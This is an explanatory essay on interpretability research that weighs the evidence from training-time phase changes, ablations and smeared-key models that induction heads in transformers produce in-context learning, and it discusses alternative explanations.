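# Evidence from training timing and architecture changes that induction heads cause in-context learning

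## Induction heads, in-context learning and how each is measured

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It continues repeated text by copying. When a word or part of a word appears a second time, the head finds the first occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues first described induction heads in two-layer models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

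In-context learning is a broader ability. A language model predicts text better when it has more preceding text to go on, even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. Many of the same researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, soon argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that induction heads may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Part of their evidence is that the heads and the ability appear in the same short, early stretch of training, and that a change to the architecture that makes the heads easier to form changes when both appear. The strength of this evidence depends on what they counted as an induction head and as in-context learning. Their measure of in-context learning is the more contestable choice.

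### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. In their running example, the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the name "The Dursleys" is four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 2.30 nats if it gave one tenth, and zero if it gave a probability of one.

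Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. A standard layer contains several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied attention-only models, which leave out the MLPs and are much easier to analyze.

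Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x$ at every position, using weight matrices of its own: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The share of attention that position $i$ pays to an earlier position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

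The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys determine where the head moves information from, and values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two functions can be studied separately, and the scores for induction heads below use this separation.

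### The two-head circuit

An induction head's behavior is usually written as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. Suppose the Harry Potter passage has already mentioned "The Dursleys" once, and the model has just read "The", "D" and "urs" again. Here A is "urs" and B is "leys", so the head predicts "leys".

A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. So at the first "leys", the stream contains information about both the current token, "leys", and the one before it, "urs".

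The induction head is in a later layer. Its key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote, so its key at the first "leys" encodes "urs". Its query at the current position encodes the current token, which is also "urs". The key and query match, so the head attends mostly to the first "leys". The value at that position encodes "leys", and adding it to the residual stream raises the logit of "leys". If nothing earlier matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

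Two heads compose when the later one uses what the earlier one wrote. In this circuit, the later head uses it in its keys. Each key then describes the preceding token, a shift that Elhage and colleagues called the "central trick". A search for "urs" therefore finds the token after "urs", which is the one to copy.

The passage also contains the singular "Dursley", presumably with a different last token, so a head that matched on "urs" alone would find competing continuations. Real induction heads often match on several preceding tokens. In a replication printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replaced the attention of individual heads in two-layer attention-only models with idealized versions and measured how much of each head's benefit to the loss survived. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to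 the previous token preserved 99% of the benefit. For the induction head, a rule that matched one token and otherwise attended to the start of the text preserved about 65%. Matching on two tokens added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's benefit unexplained.

Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another circuit for the same behavior in GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI. The first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the second head attends to the position after it. This circuit also needs two heads in different layers.

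### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer of a transformer, the residual stream at each position holds only the token there and perhaps information about its position. The match between a query and a key can therefore depend on only two tokens, the one the model has just read and the one the head might attend to. For induction, the match must also depend on the token before the attended one. At the first "leys", a first-layer key can encode "leys" but not the "urs" before it.

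One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model is equivalent to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying. Some of these rules come close to induction. For example, the name " Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, so a one-layer head can learn to predict "alph" when " Ralph" appeared earlier and the current token is "R". But the model has to learn each such rule from the training data. A two-layer induction head doesn't rely on rules about specific tokens, and the ones Elhage and colleagues found kept working on repeated sequences of random tokens, where learned rules about plausible pairs couldn't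 help.

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) defined the task as returning, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. (*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers for given tasks, notes that other variants exist.) They proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of length $n$ only if the product of its number of heads, its width and its bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

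The proof turns the induction task into a message between two people. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, and Bob holds the position of one bit, which he must name after a single message from Alice. Alice does not know Bob's position, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. The proof then builds a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with filler tokens. The filler before the bit Bob wants is a question mark, all the others are 0, and the sequence ends with another question mark. Solving the induction task at the final question mark means producing Bob's bit. In a single attention layer, Alice's tokens affect the final output only through a weighted average and a normalizing total for each head, and neither depends on where Bob's question mark is. Alice could therefore send just those numbers, and Bob could finish the calculation. If the model were small, this message would be shorter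 than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

The theorem describes how model size must grow with input length, and it rules out little at ordinary lengths. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and room for 8,192 tokens. Heads times width is already 9,216 before precision is counted, so the theorem does not rule out induction in their one-layer model. The evidence that such models fail in practice comes from training them. Olsson and colleagues never saw an induction head form in an ordinary one-layer model. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial sequences of characters. Within a sequence, each trigger character was always followed by the same output character, but the output was drawn afresh for every sequence, so a model could learn the pairing only from context. From the second occurrence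 of a trigger onward, a two-layer model predicted the output with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%, presumably in part because it could favor characters that had become unusually common in the sequence.

A standard one-layer model can't form induction heads because each position's key lacks information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues added this information with "smeared keys", which blend each position's key with the key of the position before, so induction heads no longer need a second layer.

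### Scoring individual heads

Tracing the circuit through the weights is feasible in a two-layer attention-only model but very hard in a large model with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that induction would predict next and raises that token's logit. Random tokens matter because, on ordinary text, a head could look like an induction head merely by attending to words that plausibly come next.

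The prefix-matching score covers the attention half of the definition. The authors drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. From the second repeat on, every token has an earlier copy 25 places back, and an induction head should attend to the token just after a copy, for instance the one 24 places back. The score is the average share of the head's attention that goes to such targets, over 10 sequences, so it runs from 0 to 1. (The paper's appendix describes the targets as tokens that "preceded" the same token in earlier repeats. The main text makes clear that the token after the earlier copy is meant.)

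The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. The researchers ran a head on 25 random tokens, without repeats, and converted its output directly into changes in the logits. They subtracted the mean change, kept only the increases, and computed what share of the total increase went to the attended token. They then rescaled the result to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token's logit. A third score, for previous-token heads, is the average attention from each token to the one before it on ordinary text.

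A head can score high on one half of the definition and low on the other. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a head that repeats text verbatim scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, while a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores, and these are not induction heads by their definition. Later work does not always check both halves. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored heads by attention alone, on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once, and took the top 2% in each model as its induction heads. Both scores are continuous, so any count of induction heads depends on the chosen cutoff.

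### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning across a whole model by comparing its average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of 10,000 excerpts, each 512 tokens long. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to establish the language and the kind of document, and the 500th is close to the end of the excerpt. The researchers called the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary and reported that other positions led to the same conclusions.

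Their paper gives the difference with both signs. The formal definition subtracts the loss at token 50 from the loss at token 500, which makes the score negative for a model that benefits from context, while the discussion of training reverses the order. Yin and Steinhardt also use the reversed order and call the quantity the "token-loss difference". From here on the in-context learning score is

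$$\text{average loss at token 50} - \text{average loss at token 500},$$

so that a larger positive number means more benefit from context.

In the models of Olsson and colleagues with more than one layer, this score rises early in training from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference in average log loss is a ratio of probabilities in disguise. Write $p_{50}$ and $p_{500}$ for the probabilities that the model gives to the correct token at the two positions. Then

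$$\overline{\ln p_{500}} - \overline{\ln p_{50}} = 0.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\text{geometric mean of } p_{500}}{\text{geometric mean of } p_{50}} = e^{0.4} \approx 1.49.$$

On a geometric average, the correct token is about 1.49 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50, so an average of 10% at position 50 would rise to close to 15% at position 500. The gain need not be even across tokens. A model that assigned 7.4 times the probability to the correct token in one case out of five, and did no better on the rest, would also score 0.4. Copying repeated names would produce a roughly similar pattern.

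Because the score is a difference, it can mislead in two ways. First, it ignores any gain a model makes from the first 50 tokens. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same score in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but most of its advantage arises within the first ten tokens, so the score leaves most of it out. Second, the score can rise when a model gets worse. In small attention-only models, removing most heads other than induction heads increased the score, apparently because it made ordinary predictions worse and left more for context to improve.

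Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows several solved examples of a task and then a new case. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases that the model gets right. Yin and Steinhardt gave models 10 example pairs followed by a query, on 19 language tasks with 100 prompts each. Some few-shot tasks reward copying, but *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studies abstractive tasks, where the answer need not appear in the prompt. For example, to complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima", the model must use what it learned in training. Olsson and colleagues preferred loss by position because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average. Yin and Steinhardt tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In most of them, disabling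 induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more than few-shot accuracy, and they concluded that the two "measure two very different things". Extending a finding about the in-context learning score to few-shot accuracy therefore requires separate evidence.

### The weak and the strong claim

Olsson and colleagues separated two versions of their thesis. The weak claim is that induction heads contribute some in-context learning. This is hard to doubt, because a head that correctly predicts the second "leys" in a passage has used earlier text to lower the loss late in the text. The strong claim is that induction heads contribute most in-context learning, meaning the larger part of the in-context learning score. For large models, this requires the heads to do more than literal copying. They proposed that the same heads also complete looser patterns by matching a token to a similar earlier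 one and predicting something similar to what followed it, for example when a French sentence guides its translation into German.

They graded their own evidence for each version:

| | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim (some) | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Strong claim (most) | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

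The word "causal" in this table is based mainly on ablations, which delete one head at a time from a trained model and measure the change in the model's score. The full-scale models were not ablated, and the smeared-key models had only one or two layers. Much of the evidence for the strong claim about large models is therefore the timing of events during training.

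## The simultaneous rise of induction heads and in-context learning during training

Olsson and colleagues saved copies of 34 transformers at intervals during training, took several measurements on each copy, and looked for moments when the measurements changed together. They altered nothing in this part of the work, so this timing evidence can show that induction heads and in-context learning arise at the same time, but it can't by itself show why.

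### The 34 models

Twelve of the models are small and were trained for the study. Six of these are attention-only, with one to six layers, and the other six cover the same range of layers but also have MLPs. Another six are "full-scale" models that Anthropic also used for other projects, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Of the remaining 16, 12 are repeats of the small models on a different dataset, and four are from the smeared-key experiment, two with smeared keys and two ordinary controls.

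The main dataset combined filtered web pages, internet books and several smaller sources, including about 10% Python code. No model saw the same data twice. Each small model trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens, and the researchers saved a snapshot every 50 steps. The resulting 200 snapshots per small model are about 50 million tokens apart, close enough to follow a change that takes a couple of billion tokens. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, so most of the detail comes from the small ones.

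The 34 models provide fewer than 34 independent pieces of evidence. The team trained each model only once, so we can't tell whether a result is typical of an architecture or an accident of one random starting point. Models trained on the same dataset also received the same examples in the same order.

### Four measurements that change together

In the models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stays below 0.15 nats at first, rises to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, and then hardly changes. Olsson and colleagues found this surprising because most things in machine learning improve gradually. They called this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

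To check that the jump wasn't an artifact of comparing tokens 50 and 500, the researchers plotted the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the token's position, which shows how much the loss changes for a given percentage increase in context. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling at around token 50, but afterwards it keeps falling well past that point. The logarithm of the position grows by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ between tokens 50 and 500, so a score of 0.4 means the loss falls by about 0.17 nats on average each time the context grows by a factor of $e$, or roughly 2.7.

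Over the same period, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly. The researchers checked these scores against a second measure. To calculate it, they first rated how closely each earlier head resembles a previous-token head, based on its attention on a sample text. They then tested, from the weights, whether a later head's keys use the output of such heads in the way that prefix matching requires. In the small models, this measure correlates well with the prefix-matching score, which suggests that the high-scoring heads there use the two-head circuit.

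The change is also visible in the ordinary loss curve, which averages over all tokens. This curve normally flattens steadily as training continues. During the phase change it steepens for a while before flattening again, which leaves a "bump", although the loss doesn't rise. Chris Olah, one of the authors, first noticed the bump in a two-layer model. Olah then looked at which tokens' losses changed most across it and made the connection to in-context learning.

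A bump at this scale suggests a widespread change in behavior, because learning a single skill such as arithmetic affects too few tokens to show up in the average loss. The paper describes the bump as the only place where the loss curve stops flattening steadily. That can't be exactly true of every model, since the paper also reports an unexplained spike in the loss of the six-layer model with MLPs.

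### The turn in the principal-component plot

The fourth change appears in a plot of how each model's predictions shift during training. The researchers picked one random token from each of 10,000 text excerpts and used the same tokens for every model. They represented each snapshot of a model during training by its losses on these 10,000 tokens. Two snapshots can have the same average loss but very different losses on individual tokens.

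Twelve small models with 200 snapshots each give 2,400 such lists. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in this 10,000-dimensional space along which the lists vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. These two directions become the axes of a plot in which each snapshot is a point, and joining a model's points in order traces its path through training. The small models share one pair of axes, so their paths can be compared. The six full-scale models have a separate plot.

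In models with more than one layer, the training path turns sharply during the phase change. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" interprets this turn as the main departure from the basic course of transformer training.

A bend in such a plot is weak evidence on its own. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the plot looks like for a path with no events in it at all, a random walk of $n$ steps in a space with very many dimensions. Its coordinate on the $k$-th principal component at step $t$ is proportional to

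$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

If $x$ is the first cosine and $y$ is the second, the identity $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ gives the parabola $y = 2x^2 - 1$. The walk passes the vertex exactly halfway through, so a random path also appears to change course. Training isn't a random walk, and Olsson and colleagues describe an abrupt pivot, while the parabola is smooth. But the one-layer models, plotted on the same axes, show no such turn, which is a better reason to take the reported one seriously.

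Three of the four changes are also not independent, because they are all measured from losses on the same excerpts. The loss curve is the average of the same 10,000 losses that go into the PCA plot, and the in-context learning score comes from other tokens in those excerpts. If a model suddenly gets much better at predicting tokens late in a text, its average loss has to fall and the individual losses behind the PCA plot have to change. The researchers also set the boundaries of the phase change by how fast the in-context learning score was changing, so the jump in the score necessarily falls inside them. The one coincidence that needs explaining is that the losses on real text changed at the same time as the attention patterns on random tokens, since the team's measurements don't force these two to change together.

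### One-layer models and a second dataset

The one-layer models form no induction heads, their in-context learning score stays low, and their loss curve has no bump. Among the small models, the deeper models' loss curves first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change. Olsson and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that one-layer transformers don't follow the scaling laws (regular relationships between model size and loss) that hold for deeper ones. They think the lack of induction heads may be the reason.

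This exception makes the coincidence more convincing, because one-layer models have neither the heads nor the jump. But they also lack everything else that needs two layers, and the paper calls the comparison "pretty weak evidence by itself".

The models trained on the main dataset all received the same text in the same order, so an unusual run of documents at about the two-billionth token could in principle have caused the phase change in all of them. The researchers therefore retrained the small models on a second dataset, made up only of internet books. The phase change developed in the same way, so a quirk of one dataset is an unlikely cause. The researchers did not retrain the full-scale models on this second dataset.

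### Which tokens become easier or harder

If induction heads drive the change, the improvement should be concentrated on text that repeats. Olsson and colleagues checked this on the opening of the first Harry Potter book by comparing each token's loss at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the large differences were at tokens that occur more than once. By the end of the phase change, the model was better at predicting a sequence the second time it appeared.

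The name "The Dursleys" appears several times in the passage, and the loss on its last token, "leys", drops steeply during the phase change. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rises instead. The passage has used "Mrs" twice by then, both times followed by "Dursley", so after the phase change the model predicts "D", the first token of "Dursley".

The model's worse prediction of "Potter" is more informative than its better prediction of "leys". Few kinds of learning would make a model worse at "Potter" exactly where copying the earlier text gives the wrong answer, while almost any kind could make "leys" easier, including a better general sense of names. However, the passage is a single example, which the paper presents as an anecdote, and it shows copying from context without identifying the heads responsible.

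A more systematic test on the small models connects the two. Write $\ell$ for a snapshot's list of 10,000 losses. The researchers took the change in this list over the phase change and scaled it to length one:

$$d = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

They then removed one head at a time, recorded how the losses changed, and computed the dot product of that change with $d$. A negative result means that removing the head partly undoes the phase change, raising the loss on tokens that had become easier and lowering it on tokens that had become harder. The result was negative for induction heads. In the version the paper features, they held all attention patterns fixed, so removing a previous-token head did not also stop the induction head from finding its target.

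This is firmer evidence than timing, because it shows that the heads produce the same kind of change as the phase change. The pattern has exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a non-induction head that forms in the second half of training also looks like reversing the phase change. The paper could not identify what this head does. In the four-layer model with MLPs, no heads stand out nearly as clearly as in the other models.

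### Two dates for the phase change

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their main text, but at approximately 1 to 3 billion in their description of the small models. The two ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The later range may fit the full-scale models better, since Olsson and colleagues say it falls perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training. In a small model's run of 10 billion tokens, it would fall between 25% and 50% of the way through.

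Later papers differ on which date they give. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites the same study for 1 to 3 billion.

The choice of window for the phase change affects one of the original checks. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the phase change doesn't line up with any scheduled change in the training settings, but two such changes are close by. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, ramps up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the team reduced weight decay, a pressure that keeps the weights small, at about 5 billion. If the phase change runs from 1 to 3 billion tokens, the ramp ends during it. If it runs from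 2.5 to 5 billion, the cut in weight decay falls at its edge. The small models' snapshots are frequent enough to show that the cut came after their phase change, so only the ramp remains a possible confound for those models.

The timing of the phase change depends on the training setup, so neither range applies to all transformers. An earlier study by Aoyama and Wilcox found phase changes at points from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

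### What other researchers reproduced

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment and published two replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis reported that induction heads appeared reliably in Redwood Research's own two-layer attention-only models, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam searched the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models for heads that met the paper's definition. He found likely candidates mostly from the middle layers onward. In one head of the largest GPT-2 and one head of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nearly every token in a repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed its first occurrence.

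These replications show that induction heads aren't unique to Anthropic's models or code. Neither followed a model through training or reported an in-context learning score over time, so they aren't evidence about whether induction heads and in-context learning rise at the same time. Lieberum also observed that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, and took this to mean that the data, more than the model, determines how much context the heads need to form.

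Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) later checked the timing in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, using a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using an estimate of how freely the weights can vary near their current values without changing the loss. Because these stage boundaries don't come from the in-context learning score, they avoid the circularity in how Olsson and colleagues drew theirs.

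Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads while the model's in-context learning improved. The model had already learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then common short phrases. The circuit's two previous-token heads had been strengthening since step 6,500, and the heads that would form the circuit had begun to compose even earlier, before their attention patterns showed it. Runs from other random starting points went through similar stages. The improvement in in-context learning therefore coincided with the last step of a longer process, when the second-layer heads began to match prefixes.

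Aoyama and colleagues tracked a narrower ability, recalling the next token in a repeated random sequence. In a 125-million-parameter model, this ability and the prefix-matching score changed abruptly at about the same time. Across their experiments, recall always improved suddenly after the heads' scores did. If the heads produce the ability, their scores should improve first, but part of the lag may come from the measure, since accuracy counts a token only once it becomes the model's top guess. Recall of random tokens is also close to the definition of an induction head, and the study didn't track the broader in-context learning score.

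### The argument from improbability

Olsson and colleagues use this timing to argue for a causal link. Both changes are sharp, and they happen in the same short stretch of training in many models of different sizes. Unrelated changes would be very unlikely to coincide every time, so the two are almost surely connected. The simplest connection is that induction heads are the main source of the new in-context learning.

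A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence looks. Suppose the two changes began independently, each at a random point in the first 8 billion tokens of a small model's training. The chance that they began within half a billion tokens of each other would be about one in eight. Ten of the small models trained on the main dataset have more than one layer, so the chance of a match in all ten would be $(1/8)^{10}$, about one in a billion.

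Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the models are independent, but these models share their data, its order, their training schedule and most of their architecture. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations from three random starting points each and found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point every time. If the training setup determines both when the heads form and when in-context learning improves, then a coincidence in one model would recur in all ten. On the assumptions above, its probability would be closer to one in eight than to one in a billion. Cases where the timing of one change varies and the other follows it would be much better evidence, and models that all change at about the same time provide little such evidence.

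The conclusion that there is some connection between induction heads and in-context learning is still sound, but it rests more on what changed than on the number of models. The tokens that became easier to predict are the ones induction heads predict well, the tokens that became harder are ones where copying misleads, and the one-layer models have neither induction heads nor the jump in in-context learning.

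The shared timing doesn't show whether the heads produce the gain or both have a shared cause, such as the model learning to compose its layers. This can be tested in a simple enough setting. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) follows a small transformer on a synthetic in-context learning task, with its training reduced to 19 quantities. The loss fell as three of these quantities, which together form an induction head, grew large. With only those three free to change, training went almost the same way and the head formed slightly sooner, so nothing else had to develop for the head to form or the loss to fall. But an induction head is enough to solve that task, whereas a model can benefit from context in many other ways on real text.

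### How much of the gain to credit to the heads

The size of the effect is harder to get from timing. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final in-context learning score forms during the phase change, and add that one might "naively" take this as the share due to induction heads. Their rounded figures guarantee less. A score that starts at 0.15 nats and ends at 0.4 gains

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.15}{0.40} = 62.5\%$$

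of its final value in between. For the gain to exceed 75%, the score must have started below 0.10. That is consistent with "less than 0.15", so the two statements don't conflict, but the higher figure can't be recovered from the numbers in the text.

Even an exact percentage would measure only when the gain arrived, not what produced it. It would overestimate the induction heads' contribution if other useful mechanisms formed during the same period. It could also underestimate their contribution, because induction heads may take over predictions that cruder copying rules made before. The small attention-only models suggest that this can happen. When the researchers removed heads from these models one at a time, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the in-context learning, more than the share that arrived during the phase change.

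"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the timing evidence "medium, correlational" at every model size, both for the weak claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning and for the strong claim that they account for most of it. That rating seems too generous to the strong claim. A jump in in-context learning that coincides with the heads forming is good evidence that they contribute something, but it would look much the same whether they supplied most of the gain or a third of it. The paper itself considers the case for "most" stronger at the phase change than at the end of training, since a model's mechanisms can keep changing while its score stays the same.

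## Other explanations for the simultaneous rise

Induction heads and in-context learning could rise together even if the heads caused little of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues raised the main alternative, which is that the phase change might be when a model learns to compose its layers. This ability would make possible both induction heads and any other mechanism that needs two heads in different layers.

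### Four accounts and what would separate them

The simplest explanation is that induction heads directly produce the gain. They are good candidates because the current token is more likely to have appeared before as a text gets longer, so a head that looks up earlier occurrences should help more at token 500 than at token 50. Olsson and colleagues compare induction heads to a nearest-neighbor algorithm, which predicts from the most similar earlier case and improves as the number of cases grows.

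If composition is a shared cause, induction heads produce only part of the gain in in-context learning and other composed heads produce the rest, but the timing looks the same as if induction heads produced all of it. Olsson and colleagues found this alternative most compelling for large models, which have more heads available for other mechanisms.

Induction heads might instead be a prerequisite for other mechanisms that later produce in-context learning. A model might build these mechanisms out of induction heads, or be able to learn them only once induction heads exist, and then depend on induction heads less as training continues. The leading candidates are function-vector heads, which encode the task demonstrated in a few-shot prompt. Yin and Steinhardt observed them appearing long after induction heads.

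The remaining explanation is that the in-context learning score may mostly measure copying. Names, phrases and formatting recur within a document, so much of the improvement in prediction from token 50 to token 500 may come from predicting repeats. If so, the score must rise when a model learns to copy, whatever happens to its other uses of context. Induction heads could then cause the rise in the score, but the rise might be weak evidence about other abilities, such as performing abstractive tasks.

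In principle, two experiments would distinguish these accounts. One prevents induction heads from forming while leaving the model able to compose its layers, and the other deletes the heads from a fully trained model.

| Account | Induction heads can't form, but layers can compose | Researchers delete the heads after training |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads directly produce the gain | Most of the gain never arrives | Most of the gain disappears |
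| A shared cause produces the heads and other mechanisms | Much of the gain still arrives on time | Only part of the gain disappears |
| The heads are a prerequisite for later mechanisms | The later mechanisms form late or not at all | Little changes, because other mechanisms now do the work |
| The score mostly counts copying | The score stays low, but abstractive tasks develop normally | The score falls, but accuracy on abstractive tasks barely changes |

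Deletion results are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because deleting one of two heads that do the same thing may change little. Comparisons with one-layer models can't separate the effect of induction heads from that of the supposed shared cause, because those models lack both.

Smeared keys are more useful because they give a model what it needs for induction without a second layer. Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main source of the gain, the jump should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys. If induction heads are one of several major sources, they predicted that part of the gain should come early in deeper models and the rest at the usual time. Testing whether the score mostly measures copying requires a different experiment that discourages copying during training and then checks performance on abstractive tasks, as a later training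 method called HAPAX does.

### Warm-up, data order and sparse snapshots

A shared cause could also lie in the training setup. For example, Aoyama and colleagues point out that batch size, the amount of text a model sees per update, affects both when induction heads form and when attention starts to follow grammatical structure.

The most suspect training setting in Olsson and colleagues' runs is the warm-up, the early increase in the learning rate, which was still under way when the small models' phase change began. Larger updates could have sped up everything the model was learning and made unrelated measurements steepen together.

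Two comparisons make the warm-up an unlikely cause. The one-layer models went through the same warm-up without a jump. And Hoogland and colleagues trained their two-layer model with no learning-rate schedule at all, yet induction heads and in-context learning still rose together. Each of their training steps used 100 excerpts of 1,024 tokens, or 102,400 tokens, so the rise between steps 8,500 and 17,000 ran from

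$$8{,}500 \times 102{,}400 \approx 0.87 \text{ billion} \quad \text{to} \quad 17{,}000 \times 102{,}400 \approx 1.74 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

The warm-up may still have affected exactly when the phase change occurred in Anthropic's models. The small models all shared the same warm-up, which could help explain why they changed at such similar points in training.

The order of the data is easier to dismiss. Olsson and colleagues' books-only models already made an accident of ordering unlikely. Hoogland and colleagues tested this more directly with five runs that differed in starting weights and batch order, and all five went through the same first four stages. But they compared the runs on overall loss and on their estimate of how freely the weights can vary, not head by head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) filled part of that gap with four runs of the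 same architecture, again with different starting weights and batch orders. Different heads learned induction in different runs, but the overall course of development was very similar.

Reshuffling the training text, however, does not change its makeup. If short phrases are always easier to learn from natural text than long-range repetition, every model will learn things in a similar order, whether or not one development causes the next.

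The main problem with the full-scale models is that Olsson and colleagues saved them so rarely. They saved a snapshot each time the step count doubled, so three of the snapshots fall at about 1.07, 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens, though the last of these comes even later in the two largest models. At most one snapshot therefore falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the range that the main text gives for the phase change. In Hoogland and colleagues' small model, the entire rise happens within a single doubling, between steps 8,500 and 17,000. If a large model develops similarly, its entire phase change could fit between two neighboring snapshots, and no one could recover the order of events.

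### What a flat score can hide

After the phase change, the score stays at about 0.4 nats while the losses at tokens 50 and 500 keep falling. The score is the difference between these losses, so they must fall by about the same amount. In an invented example, if the loss at token 50 falls from 3.4 to 3.0 nats over the rest of training, the loss at token 500 must fall from 3.0 to 2.6.

The same 0.4 nats can come from different sources at different times. As a model learns more names and facts from its training data, it should rely less on the context for some of the tokens it used to copy. Copying would then contribute less to the score, and something else would have to make up the difference. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later gains are harder to make because the model already predicts the easier tokens by position 50. They call it a mystery that growing ability and growing difficulty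 balance so exactly. They also suggest a simpler possibility, that what a model learns from context overlaps little with what it learns from training. The gains would then never get harder, and the original mechanism could keep producing them.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that the set of induction heads changes during training. Xu screened every head in three open models, each using about a billion parameters per token, at ten points in training. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. The heads that passed when induction first formed overlapped by only about a third with those that passed at the end, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of 12 heads that share six overlap by a third.

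Some of this turnover may be heads drifting across the cutoff. But when Xu disabled groups of the early heads late in training, those that had become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token whatever the text, no longer mattered. Those that had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token, still mattered, probably because finding that copy is a step in another version of the induction circuit.

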